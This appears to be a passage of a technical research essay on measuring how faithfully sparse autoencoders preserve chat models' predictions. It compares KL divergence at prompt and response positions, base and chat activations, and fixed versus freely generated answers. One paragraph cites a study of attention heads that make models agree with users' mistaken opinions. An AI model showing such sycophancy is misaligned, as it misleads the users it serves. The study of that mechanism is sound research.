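Rofin and colleagues provide a measure that could reveal repurposing. They remove one feature $w$ at position $i$ and compute $d_j$, the KL divergence between the model's predictions of token $j$ with and without it. Then they take the ratio

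$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

which is high if the feature matters mostly for later tokens and low if it matters mostly for the next one. They computed it for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, where the features with extreme values in either direction were more often about code or other formal text. A researcher could compute $Q$ on the same user prompts in a base model and its chat version. If the ratio rose because the features had more effect on the response, that would be evidence of repurposing. If it rose only because they had less effect on the next token, it would not.

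The available evidence is less direct, and most of it doesn't separate prompt positions from the rest.

### How well base-model SAEs fit chat activations

The 2024 experiments that spliced SAEs into Mistral-7B Instruct, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat and the chat version of the first Gemma 2B also tested how much fine-tuning had changed the activations. An SAE trained on the base model can reconstruct activations only from the features it learned there. If it reconstructs the chat model's activations well, most of the chat model's activity must lie in directions that the base model already used.

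On user prompts, the base-model SAE had 28% more reconstruction error than the chat-model SAE in Mistral and 36% more in Qwen, though it still explained more than half of the variance in both models. On rollouts, Mistral's two SAEs raised the loss by similar amounts.

This supports the view that the activations changed moderately, but it doesn't show how much of the extra error on prompts is due to fine-tuning. Both SAEs were trained on general text without a chat template, and the chat-model SAE also did worse on prompts than on such text (an FVU of 0.37 against 0.31). The base-model SAE may reconstruct templated text less accurately. Running it on the base model's own activations for the same prompts would show how much of its error existed before fine-tuning.

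The same team also found evidence that an SAE can learn the change from little data. They trained Mistral's base-model SAE on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, and it then performed about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. They tested this on general text, so the result is only weak evidence about user prompts.

Gemma's base-model SAE, the one that failed on everything, had an FVU well above 1, so always guessing the mean activation would have been much better. Even an FVU that bad doesn't prove that the chat model lost information. Suppose fine-tuning had added the same vector $\delta$ to every activation, and the SAE kept producing its old reconstructions, with errors that average zero. Then

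$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $x$ is the activation before the shift. If the FVU was 0.3 to begin with and $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is twice the variance, it rises to 2.3. Subtracting $\delta$ would restore everything. Gemma's failure shows a large change, and it leaves open whether anything was lost.

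An SAE can have a good FVU and still miss a small feature that exists only in the chat model. A good FVU also doesn't show whether later positions still use the old features in the same way. These SAEs used activations from a middle layer, so they provide no evidence about the last layers, where the network forms its predictions.

### Following instructions without training on them

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) tests how well a model answers instructions after fine-tuning without any prompts. If the base model's activations at prompt positions lacked what an assistant needs, the fine-tuned model should answer badly. The method, called Response Tuning, deletes the instructions and the marker for the user's turn from ordinary instruction datasets, then trains the model on only the assistant's marker and the response. At test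 time, the model receives instructions in the usual template.

Masking the instructions still allows the response loss to shape the activations at the user's words. Response Tuning deletes the instructions from the training data, so training on the responses changes activations at a user's words only by altering the weights that all positions share.

The experiment covered four base models and three datasets of 1,000 to 52,000 responses. Human judges accepted 84% of the answers from the tuned Gemma 2 2B models and 90% of those from the 9B models, averaged over the datasets. The base models rarely gave a valid answer before tuning. When An and colleagues added refusals to the training responses, the models learned to refuse unsafe requests nearly as often as normally tuned models, although no training example paired an unsafe request with a refusal.

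The models followed instructions less exactly than normally tuned ones. On InFoBench, which breaks each instruction into separate requirements, the Llama-3.1-8B model met 69% of them after Response Tuning and 77% after ordinary tuning on the same data. The figures for Gemma 2 9B were 74% and 79%. In direct comparisons by an automatic judge, Response Tuning won about 38% of the time with the 2B models and 40% with the 9B models, where 50% would mean the two methods were tied.

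So pretraining already teaches a model to represent a request well enough for later positions to act on it. The remaining gap of 5 to 8 percentage points may exist because ordinary tuning shapes the prompt's activations for the response. But ordinary tuning also teaches the response positions how to use an instruction and makes the model familiar with the marker for the user's turn, which Response Tuning never shows it. Either of these could also contribute to the gap. The experiment measured answers, not activations, so it can't separate these effects or show that ordinary chat tuning leaves the prompt's activations unchanged.

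Studies of individual attention heads also find that fine-tuning adjusts mechanisms that already exist. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined heads that represent the task in a prompt as words, comparing base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The two versions had largely the same heads, with comparable effects, but the instruct models had more of them for most tasks.

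*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined heads that make a model agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The base and instruct models shared seven of their ten strongest heads in the earlier of two groups, and nine of ten in the later group. The instruct model's ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051). That ratio overstates the change, because choosing the strongest heads after tuning tends to pick those whose effect grew. A line fitted across the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which implies a smaller increase.

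A stronger head is consistent with repurposing, since the response gets information from the prompt through attention. But a head's effect can grow either because the prompt's activations carry a clearer signal or because later positions respond more strongly to the same signal. Neither study shows which of these happened.

### Probes that predict the answer from the prompt

Probes can test whether the prompt's activations contain information about the response before the model writes it. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) trains a linear probe to predict Llama3.1-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question from the activation at the last input token, in layer 18 of 32. The model writes out its reasoning after that token and before its answer.

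In the first experiment, the probe beat chance on all eight question sets, and on one of them it matched the model's later answer 88% of the time. Across 27 classification datasets, Ashok and May used the probe's answer when its confidence was high and otherwise had the model write out its reasoning. This reduced the compute needed to run the model by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4%.

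We can't learn much about masked positions from these results. The last input token is the only prompt position whose output the model needs, because it predicts the first word of the response, and in a chat model that prediction carries loss. On one dataset, Ashok and May also trained probes at every token of the question. Probe accuracy was close to chance in the first quarter of the question, then rose steadily, with a large jump at the final tokens. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because activations at early tokens can't depend on words that come later.

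The experiment also doesn't compare the model with an earlier version. Llama3.1-8B normally refers to the base model, and the prompts were plain text with worked examples, so pretraining alone may be enough to make the answer predictable. An experiment would show that fine-tuning repurposed these activations only if the same probes predicted the answer better after fine-tuning than before, and if changing the activations along a probe's direction changed the answer.

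In another test, the probes predicted whether the model would refuse a request. They gave confident predictions for 83% of a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. But the model had instructions to refuse harmful requests, so a probe could do well by detecting harmful requests without detecting any sign of the model's decision.

A probe that predicts distant tokens from an activation doesn't prove that training shaped the activation for later use. Rofin and colleagues trained a linear layer to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from Gemma's activations. The features that contributed most to these predictions tended to have a lower $Q$, so they mattered relatively more for the immediate next token, which fits the breadcrumbs explanation. How far ahead a model prepares also varies with the task. *Internal Planning in Language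 Models* (2025) found that activations before the first output token were informative mainly about the next few tokens when a model generated text from a formal grammar, but about much later tokens when it had to find a path through a graph.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 such models, including some trained on false facts about baking, bad medical advice or a word-guessing game. They ran each model and the model it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 samples of web text, then averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

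The average difference often revealed the subject of the training. When the team translated it into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant at the most informative position. Adding a scaled-up version of the difference to the model's activations during generation produced text that resembled the training data. An AI agent that could see these results and ask the models five questions identified the general subject in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but couldn't see the results.

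This result doesn't prove that fine-tuning changes activations at positions excluded from the loss. Minder and colleagues trained 20 of the 33 models on synthetic documents, treating the documents as additional pretraining data. Such documents have no prompt to mask, so every token would normally carry loss, including the first five. The other 13 models came from earlier projects, and anyone using those as evidence about masked positions would first have to check how each project set its loss.

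The experiment shows that narrow training can shift activations on unrelated text, but it doesn't show how much of the shift would remain if the loss covered only responses. It also used web text rather than user messages in a chat template.

It does include a causal test of whether the shift harms prediction. If $P$ is the projection onto the direction of the average difference, the team replaced the fine-tuned activation with

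$$\tilde{h} = P\,h_{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h_{\text{tuned}}$$

which restores the original model's value along that one direction and keeps everything else. On the fine-tuning documents, the loss rose in all three models they tested. On ordinary web text it fell for Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model, so this is another case in which an intervention improves a model's cross-entropy. For Gemma 3 1B it rose slightly, by about as much as it did for comparison directions.

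In the first two models, the shift helped with the training documents and interfered with other text. This harm doesn't fit the definition of degradation very well, because it came from a nearly constant vector and there is no sign that the models had stopped computing what they needed. Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting to documents that all share a subject. Adding one ordinary web document for every ten synthetic ones reduced the traces substantially.

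The team compared base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B and found no clear change in average activations from ordinary chat tuning, which covers a wide mix of subjects. The only notable exception was one token position in Qwen. This is limited evidence that the activations are similar, because the method averages over thousands of texts. If chat tuning moved activations one way for a question about cooking and the opposite way for a question about law, the two changes would cancel out in the average.

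### Changes in the late layers

The loss on response tokens still shapes middle-layer activations at prompt positions. It trains the final layers mostly at response positions, although the same weights also process the prompt. This suggests looking in the final layers for a mismatch between the information in prompt activations and the model's predictions. Comparing base and chat models layer by layer can test part of this idea.

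Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, compared six pairs of base and instruct models. At each layer $l$, Zhou converted the activation into a next-token distribution $p_l$ and measured its distance from the model's own final distribution $p_L$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_l\,\|\,p_L)$$

A large value in a late layer means the model's prediction is still changing there. Instruct models had larger values than their base models in all six pairs. When Zhou matched predictions for final confidence and spread, the difference was still 0.43 nats with one way of decoding the layers and 0.76 with another, so it didn't come simply from instruct models being more confident.

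The chat template accounts for a large part of the effect. When Zhou ran identical response tokens through both models, the difference was 1.18 nats with the instruct model's template and 0.55 without it. Comparing base and chat activations with the template applied to only one model would therefore mix the effects of the template and fine-tuning in roughly equal parts.

Swapping parts between the models suggested that the late MLPs (layers 19 to 31 in Llama 3.1 8B) contribute most to the late-layer distance. Across five model families, putting the base model's late MLPs into the instruct model reduced that distance by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.10 for the early MLPs and 0.23 for the middle ones. Putting the instruct model's late MLPs into the base model raised it by 0.34 nats, while random disturbances of matched size had almost no effect. This second result is less certain, because in a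 follow-up that varied which layers counted as late, the rise was only 0.07 nats and could have been zero.

Judges preferred the original Gemma 3 4B instruct model to the version with the base model's late MLPs in 95% of comparisons on assistant-style prompts. Accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed (52% against 48%). In this model, the late MLPs seem to matter more for how it answers than for its general knowledge.

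These results show that fine-tuning changes a model's computation, but not that it degrades it. Zhou doesn't report prompt and response positions separately, and the distance to a model's own final prediction doesn't measure how well it predicts users. But the results fit a simple explanation of why a chat model might predict users badly while still understanding them: the middle layers keep most of what they learned in pretraining, and the late layers, which fine-tuning adapted to the assistant's text, make poor use of it at prompt positions.

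A researcher could test this account by replacing the chat model's final MLP and output layer with the base model's at every prompt position except the last. The response would stay the same, because no later position uses what these parts produce. If the loss on the user's words fell most of the way to the base model's level, the chat model's activations would still contain the information needed to predict those words, and the problem would be in the parts that were replaced. If the loss didn't fall, the problem might start earlier in the network, or the base model's parts might not work with the chat model's activations. Training a new readout on those activations could show which explanation is right.

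## Comparing output distributions with KL divergence

Delta loss on a user's message depends partly on the words the user chose. KL divergence avoids this by comparing the altered model's whole next-token distribution with the clean model's at the same position. Interpretability researchers use it to train and test SAEs, mostly on ordinary text, where cross-entropy would work nearly as well. KL divergence is more useful on user prompts, but its values there are harder to interpret than they seem.

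### One position, two directions

The researcher runs both models over the same recorded conversation. At position $i$ each has read the same tokens, and each gives a distribution over what comes next, $p_i$ for the clean model and $p'_i$ for the altered one. The divergence between them is

$$D_i = \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p'_i) = \sum_v p_i(v)\log\frac{p_i(v)}{p'_i(v)}$$

The actual next token has no effect on $D_i$, but it becomes part of the context for position $i+1$, so the results still depend on the choice of text. An average over user messages measures how much the two models differ in the contexts those users created.

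Swapping the two distributions gives a different number. Suppose the user has typed "And", and the model is choosing between "Chile", "Bolivia" and a third word:

| What the splice does | Clean model | Altered model | KL(clean ‖ altered) | KL(altered ‖ clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly rules out "Bolivia" | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Brings in "Bolivia" | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.44 | 1.13 |

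KL(clean ‖ altered) is largest when the altered model assigns low probability to a token that the clean model rates as likely. It is the natural default for measuring fidelity because it equals the expected delta loss on text sampled from the clean model. KL(altered ‖ clean) is worth adding if the concern is that a splice introduces new predictions, since it is largest when the altered model assigns high probability to a token that is unlikely under the clean model.

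### Averaging by role

KL needs no target token, so the code that computes it has no labels to shift, and it is easy to assign positions to the wrong role. The output at a position belongs with the token it predicts. If $S_r$ is the set of positions whose next token has role $r$, the average for that role is

$$\bar{D}_r = \frac{1}{|S_r|}\sum_{i\in S_r} D_i$$

In the conversation about capitals, seven of the fourteen predictions are of the user's words, three are of markers that open a turn, and four are of the assistant's words and closing markers.

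Averaging KL over the whole conversation can hide differences between roles. If the prompt has 300 tokens and the answer has 30, a splice with a mean KL of 0.05 nats on the prompt and 0.60 on the answer averages 0.10 nats overall. A splice with 0.10 on both has the same average, although its KL on the answer is only a sixth as large.

The divergence can also depend on a token's position within a role. Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared base and chat models in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) and found that the divergence was more than three times as large over tokens 2 to 10 of the response as over the whole response. A test with short answers would therefore give a higher average than one with long answers for the same pair of models.

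### KL divergence in SAE research

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports KL divergence along with the change in cross-entropy for SAEs trained on GPT-2 small and GPT-4. As the SAEs grew, with the number of active features held fixed, both measures followed a power law in the squared reconstruction error. When the measures change together like this, it matters little which one a team reports. The power law did not hold in some cases, such as when the researchers changed the number of active features after training.

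Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, made KL the training objective. They argued that squared error rewards an SAE for copying large parts of the activation whether or not the network uses them. Their end-to-end SAE puts its reconstruction into the frozen model, runs the remaining layers, and learns from the resulting change in the output:

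$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is the clean model's distribution, $\hat{y}$ is the distribution with the SAE in place, and $\phi$ sets the penalty on feature activity. The team compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts:

| Training objective | Active features per token | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
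|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| KL | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| KL and squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained on KL needed fewer than half as many features as the one trained on squared error, but it left the network's activations at later layers much further from the original ones. The network was reaching similar predictions through different intermediate activations. The third objective also penalises squared error at every layer after the splice, which brought the later activations close to those obtained with the SAE trained on squared error.

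KL at a prompt position can be low even when the keys and values that the assistant's tokens attend to have changed, so a low value doesn't prove that the prompt's representation is intact. Measuring KL at the response positions as well would detect a change that affects the answer.

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because every step runs the language model twice, once with the SAE and once without it. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit came from training SAEs on squared error as usual and adding KL for only the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. This cut the gap in cross-entropy between the spliced and clean models by 20–50%. It matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time, but did worse in the sparsest setting, with 20 active features.

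A very small, rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights captured more than half of the improvement. Karvonen takes this as a sign that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple, easily corrected fault. Training on KL alone gave almost the same cross-entropy as training on both KL and squared error, but made the reconstruction much worse.

McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs in a similar way. Their objective is

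$$L = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

where MSE is the squared error and $\beta$ is the weight the researcher wants to give KL. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives Karvonen's objective. The scaling factor $\alpha$ is there because the two terms have very different sizes. Karvonen saw ratios between 50 and 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and the scale of the activations.

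The value of this loss is almost exactly the MSE, whatever the KL, because $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$ is nearly equal to MSE. Training can still reduce KL because it treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Leaving out the tiny $10^{-8}$, that gradient is

$$\nabla L = \frac{\text{MSE}}{1+\beta}\left(\frac{\nabla\,\text{MSE}}{\text{MSE}} + \beta\,\frac{\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

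so what counts is the proportional change in each term. With $\beta = 1$, a 1% fall in KL is worth as much as a 1% fall in squared error. A log of the total loss therefore can't show whether the KL is improving, and anyone monitoring such a run has to plot the two terms separately.

The written formulas differ in direction: Braun's and Karvonen's put the altered model first, while Gemma Scope 2's puts the clean model first. All three separate the distributions with a comma, as in a function call, and the KL function in PyTorch, the library most researchers use, reverses the usual mathematical order of the arguments. The code may therefore compute the divergence in the opposite direction from the one the formula suggests, so it is worth checking the code before comparing KL values between projects.

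None of these four projects reports KL separately for prompts and responses. Braun and colleagues and Karvonen used general text and models without chat tuning, so they had no roles to separate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports averages over all tokens. McDougall and colleagues had chat data, but their objective doesn't weight tokens by role, and their main measures of fidelity are delta loss and FVU. Lieberum and colleagues used the same two measures but separated user prompts from rollouts.

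More recent work on chat models hasn't settled on KL either. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports variance explained and loss recovered, partly on a mixture in which 35% of the text is chat conversations. It concludes from high loss recovered that the SAEs preserve the models' predictions, but loss recovered can't establish that for the user's side of those conversations. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studies models that write by refining a passage over several steps, avoids the problem by scoring its instruction data only on the text the model generated.

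Training an end-to-end SAE for a chat model would require choosing which positions the KL term covers, a choice these projects could leave open. If the term covers every position, long prompts dominate it, and the SAE uses much of its limited capacity to preserve predictions of the user's words. If it covers only the response, the SAE still learns about the prompt, because gradients from the response reach its reconstructions at prompt positions, as they do in masked fine-tuning. The best weighting of prompt and response positions depends on what the SAE is for, and none of the four projects tests such a weighting.

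A low KL is also weaker evidence of an SAE's quality if the SAE was trained to minimize KL. Karvonen found that end-to-end SAEs had similar cross-entropy to the briefly tuned ones but did notably worse on several SAEBench tasks, such as changing one fact about a city without changing the others.

### What counts as a large value

A KL of 0.1 nats means little by itself. The reconstruction may have lost something important, or the model's predictions at that layer may be so sensitive that any error of the same size would do as much damage. Comparing the SAE's error with a random error of equal length helps to separate these cases:

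$$x_{\text{rand}} = x + \lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert\,u$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length 1. The researcher splices in $x_{\text{rand}}$ instead of $\hat{x}$ and computes the KL again.

Wes Gurnee made this comparison in GPT-2 small in 2024 and found that the SAE's errors changed the predictions much more than the random errors did. The SAE seemed to make systematic errors in directions that strongly affected the network's output. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the result on about 2 million tokens of web text but questioned the baseline. Real activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A direction chosen uniformly at random lies mostly along those with little variation, and the network responds weakly to it.

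They therefore generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and used the difference between two of them as the direction. The KL from these errors was generally much closer to the KL from the SAE's errors. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal, though other layers varied considerably. Most of the apparent fault in the SAEs may have come from comparing their errors with unrealistically mild ones.

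It matters that the direction is the difference between *two* random activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) instead moves each real activation $x$ towards a random one with matching statistics, which also subtracts part of $x$. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions containing this subtraction changed the output more, so a baseline built that way changes the output too much and makes an SAE look better than it is.

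The same test shows that end-to-end SAEs keep their KL low despite large reconstruction errors because their errors lie in directions that, up to a certain length, have little effect on the network's output. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched the error of an ordinary SAE, the KL rose much as it did for their new baseline. For end-to-end SAEs, the KL stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50, then climbed steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

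A baseline is even more necessary at prompt positions, because the predictions may be more or less sensitive there than in the response. In *Llama Scope* (2024), for example, one SAE raised the loss by 0.162 nats in Llama 3.1 8B but by only 0.090 in the instruct version. The SAE was trained on the base model, so the lower figure is unlikely to mean that it fits the instruct model better. *Llama Scope* suggests that the tasks used for the instruct model were more robust to the SAE's errors.

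These invented values show how a baseline can reverse a conclusion about roles:

| Predictions of | KL with SAE (nats) | KL with matched random error (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the user's words | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| the assistant's words | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3.0 |

The SAE's raw KL is higher on the user's words, which suggests that it does worse there. Compared with random errors of the same size, though, it does worse on the assistant's words, where its errors are three times as harmful. For a fair comparison, the random errors should match the covariance of activations from the same role and replace the SAE's errors at exactly the same positions.

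Setting the activation to zero is a poor baseline for KL, as it is for cross-entropy. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports 98.2% of loss recovered for its largest SAE in GPT-4, but the loss with the SAE spliced in was about what would be expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Dividing a KL by the KL from zeroing would similarly understate the degradation.

### The clean chat model or the base model

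KL also needs a reference model. To test whether a reconstruction is faithful, the reference has to be the clean chat model, even if it predicts user text badly. Comparing the chat model with its base model instead measures what fine-tuning changed. That comparison requires a shared vocabulary, which base and chat versions usually have, apart from added template markers.

Using both references on the same splice would test the idea that an SAE lowers the loss on user prompts by undoing some of the fine-tuning. If it does, then

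$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{spliced}}) < \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}})$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{chat}}\,\|\,p_{\text{spliced}})$ would still count the whole change as a loss of fidelity. Comparing against random errors matters here too, because flattening an overconfident chat model's output distribution could alone bring it closer to the base model's.

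Researchers who study fine-tuning have used the base model in this way, mainly on responses. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) describes work by Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, who start from the tokens where the two models' predictions diverge most, then look for the features that would do most to close the gap if added to the base model. The features come from an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations, which Dumas and colleagues call a diff-SAE.

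Each term in the KL sum belongs to one token in the vocabulary, so a researcher can see which tokens account for a divergence. On a user's message, this could reveal how fine-tuning changed the model's predictions of what users write. KL measures how far the predictions moved, not whether they moved towards what people write, so a large KL wouldn't show that the chat model predicts users worse. As with cross-entropy, researchers should run the base model on a plain transcript as well as the templated one.

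Dumas and colleagues took a third approach. They ran the base model's layer 13 activations through the remaining layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and measured the KL from the real chat model. That value is their baseline. They then added a method's estimate of the difference between the models' activations and computed how much of the gap it closed:

$$\text{KL recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{with estimate}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

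The diff-SAE recovered 88%, and a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for both models at once, recovered 60%. Adding only what the crosscoder had failed to capture also recovered 60%, and adding only what the diff-SAE had failed to capture recovered 30%. The percentages are not shares of a whole, since each method's pair adds up to more than 100%.

The diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance it was trained to reconstruct, compared with 91% for an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model, but it reproduced the chat model's predictions better. Dumas and colleagues suggest that some of the difference between base and chat activations has no effect on behaviour. If so, reconstruction error overstates how much fine-tuning changed the model. Minder and colleagues used nearly the same procedure for the crosscoder and scored only response tokens, so neither result shows how much of the difference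 at prompt positions affects the model's predictions of what users write.

### Fidelity to outputs that nobody uses

The main objection to measuring KL at prompt positions is that it penalizes an SAE for changing predictions that have no practical value. Fine-tuning didn't train the chat model to predict the user's words, and the software discards those predictions when the model answers, so changing them doesn't harm the conversation.

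Suppose the clean model gives the question mark after "Chile" a probability of 0.70 and the spliced model gives it 0.40. The KL at that position is at least 0.18 nats, which is more than the delta loss of many published SAEs. If the spliced model still answers "Santiago" with the same confidence as the clean model, that KL is a false alarm for someone who wants to explain the answer. KL at the prompt can also miss a real fault, such as a reconstruction that loses the name of the country.

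It is also unclear how closely the spliced model should match the clean one. If the clean model assigns high probability to the wrong next word in the user's message and the spliced model is wrong in a slightly different way, the change may be noise that doesn't need explaining. KL limits this problem by giving little weight to tokens to which the clean model assigned low probability, and a random-error baseline gives some idea of how much change is unremarkable. However, neither removes the problem when the clean model is confident in a wrong guess.

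The network still computes predictions at prompt tokens, whether or not anyone uses them. When a splice at a middle layer changes these predictions far more than a matched random error does, it has disturbed something that the later layers use. The experiments with myopic training found that, in small models, the features that predict the next word are often the ones later positions need, so the disturbance may well matter at those positions too. Measuring KL on the prompt also gives a value for every token of the message, even when the answer is a single word.

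This reply is persuasive for an early or middle layer, where a high KL is a reason to check whether the response changes too. It is much weaker near the end of the network, and it fails after the last layer because a splice there at an ordinary prompt position can't affect the response.

For some purposes the objection doesn't apply. A researcher who wants to know what the chat model predicts users will say is studying the predictions on prompt tokens directly, so an SAE that distorts them is the wrong tool even if it preserves the answers. It is also the wrong tool for a project that aims to account for everything the network computes. A team that only wants to explain or control responses has neither of these reasons to preserve the prompt predictions, and could accept a high KL there in exchange for a sparser SAE.

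## Measuring what prompt positions do to the response

A team that only wants to explain or control a chat model's answers can measure the answers directly. It changes only the activations at prompt positions, then compares what the model predicts or writes in the response with and without the change.

### Scoring a fixed response

The cheaper version gives the clean and altered models the same response to read, a practice known as teacher forcing:

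1. Give the clean model a prompt, sample a response at temperature 1.0 and save the text.
2. Run the clean model over the prompt and response together. Keep its next-token distribution for every response token, including the marker that ends the answer.
3. Run the model over the same text again, but replace the activations at the prompt positions with their reconstructions. At response positions, let the model compute its activations as usual.
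4. Compute the KL divergence between the two distributions for each response token.
5. Repeat for many prompts, then report the average for the first response token, the second and so on, as well as the mean over all of them.

With the usual one-token shift, scoring starts with the output at the last prompt position. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) uses the same shift to test chat models stored at lower numerical precision, and by default it also scores text that the original model wrote. It compares whole models, so it uses no splice that could be limited to the prompt.

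The last prompt position needs separate treatment because its output predicts the first response token. Running the test with and without a splice there shows how much the result depends on it. Splicing the clean activations back into the clean model is also a useful check, since the KL should be zero and any other result points to a bug.

The score can disagree with KL at the prompt, as in this invented example. A user writes "My sister can't eat nuts. Suggest a cake." The clean model's answer has 50 tokens, one of which names the cake. For that token, it gives "lemon" a probability of 0.60, "walnut" 0.01 and everything else 0.39. One splice removes the information about which kind of food the sister can't eat, which changes the probabilities to 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. A second splice changes only the model's predictions of how the user will phrase the request.

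| Invented splice | Mean KL on the user's words | Mean KL on the answer | Highest KL in the answer | Answers that suggest walnut cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the kind of food | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 1% → 40% |
| Changes the expected phrasing | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 1% → 1% |

KL on the prompt tokens ranks the two splices in the opposite order from their effect on the answer. The splice that changes the answer more barely changes the predictions within the prompt, as with the lost country name in the conversation about capitals. Mean KL over the answer ranks them correctly, but its value of 0.01 nats looks harmless because it averages the one token that matters with 49 unchanged ones. The per-token KL curve shows a spike at that token.

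At the far end of the curve, only long responses are left, so a change there may reflect which prompts produce long answers. A low KL late in the response also doesn't prove that the model has recovered from the splice, because the fixed text can reveal the answer. Once "lemon" appears in the text, the altered model will go on predicting a recipe for lemon cake, and its KL may fall to almost zero even though it would often have suggested walnut if it had written the response itself.

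### Letting the altered model answer

In the free-running version, the altered model writes its own answer. The splice applies only while the model reads the prompt, and the model then generates normally while attending to the altered keys and values at the prompt positions. The researcher samples several answers per prompt from each model with the same settings, and a program or a judge scores each answer on whether it solves the task or refuses it.

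Free generation takes much more computation than using a fixed response. A network can process all the tokens of a fixed response in parallel, so each splice needs one pass per response. Free generation needs a separate step for every token of every sample, and often a second model to grade the result.

The results are also noisier. With 1,000 independent answers from each model, a fall in refusals from 5% to 4% is only about one standard error of the difference. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, which makes the real uncertainty larger. KL can detect much smaller changes because it uses the full distribution at every token.

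The two versions have a mathematical connection. Let $P$ and $P'$ be the clean and altered models' distributions over whole responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and let $D_j$ be the KL at response token $j$. If the clean model wrote the fixed responses at temperature 1.0, the chain rule for KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid x)\,\|\,P'(y \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\Big[\sum_j D_j\Big]$$

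So the *sum* over the response, averaged over samples, measures how far apart the models are as writers of complete answers. For any behaviour $A$ that a grader can recognise from the response, such as a refusal, Pinsker's inequality then limits how much its probability can change:

$$\big|P(A \mid x) - P'(A \mid x)\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y \mid x)\,\|\,P'(y \mid x)\big)}$$

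In the cake example the sum is 0.48 nats, so no behaviour can become more or less common by more than 49 percentage points. Walnut suggestions rise by 39 points. A sum of 0.02 nats would limit the change to 10 points, but in a 200-token response that is an average of only 0.0001 nats per token. At 0.01 nats per token the sum is 2 nats and the limit is 100 points, so a change of any size is possible. A fixed-text score can therefore guarantee that behaviour is nearly unchanged only when the score is extremely small. Otherwise the researcher has to generate answers to measure the change.

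A common shortcut is to score only the first response token. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) does this because generating full answers for every layer it tests would take a lot of compute. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) patches prompt positions in models that read values off bar charts, and scores the complete answer under teacher forcing because a number can span several tokens.

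Research on speeding up chat services by reusing a prompt's stored keys and values, known as a KV cache, gives evidence of how much the shortcut misses. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) had an updated model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, answer questions from a cache that its predecessor had computed. The updated model processed the question itself, so only the earlier part of the prompt relied on the predecessor's cache. On one set of questions about long documents, the first answer token matched the updated model's normal choice in 87.5% of cases, but 46.2% of answers diverged later. On another set, about 89% of first tokens matched, but the average answer score fell from 61.7 to 54.7.

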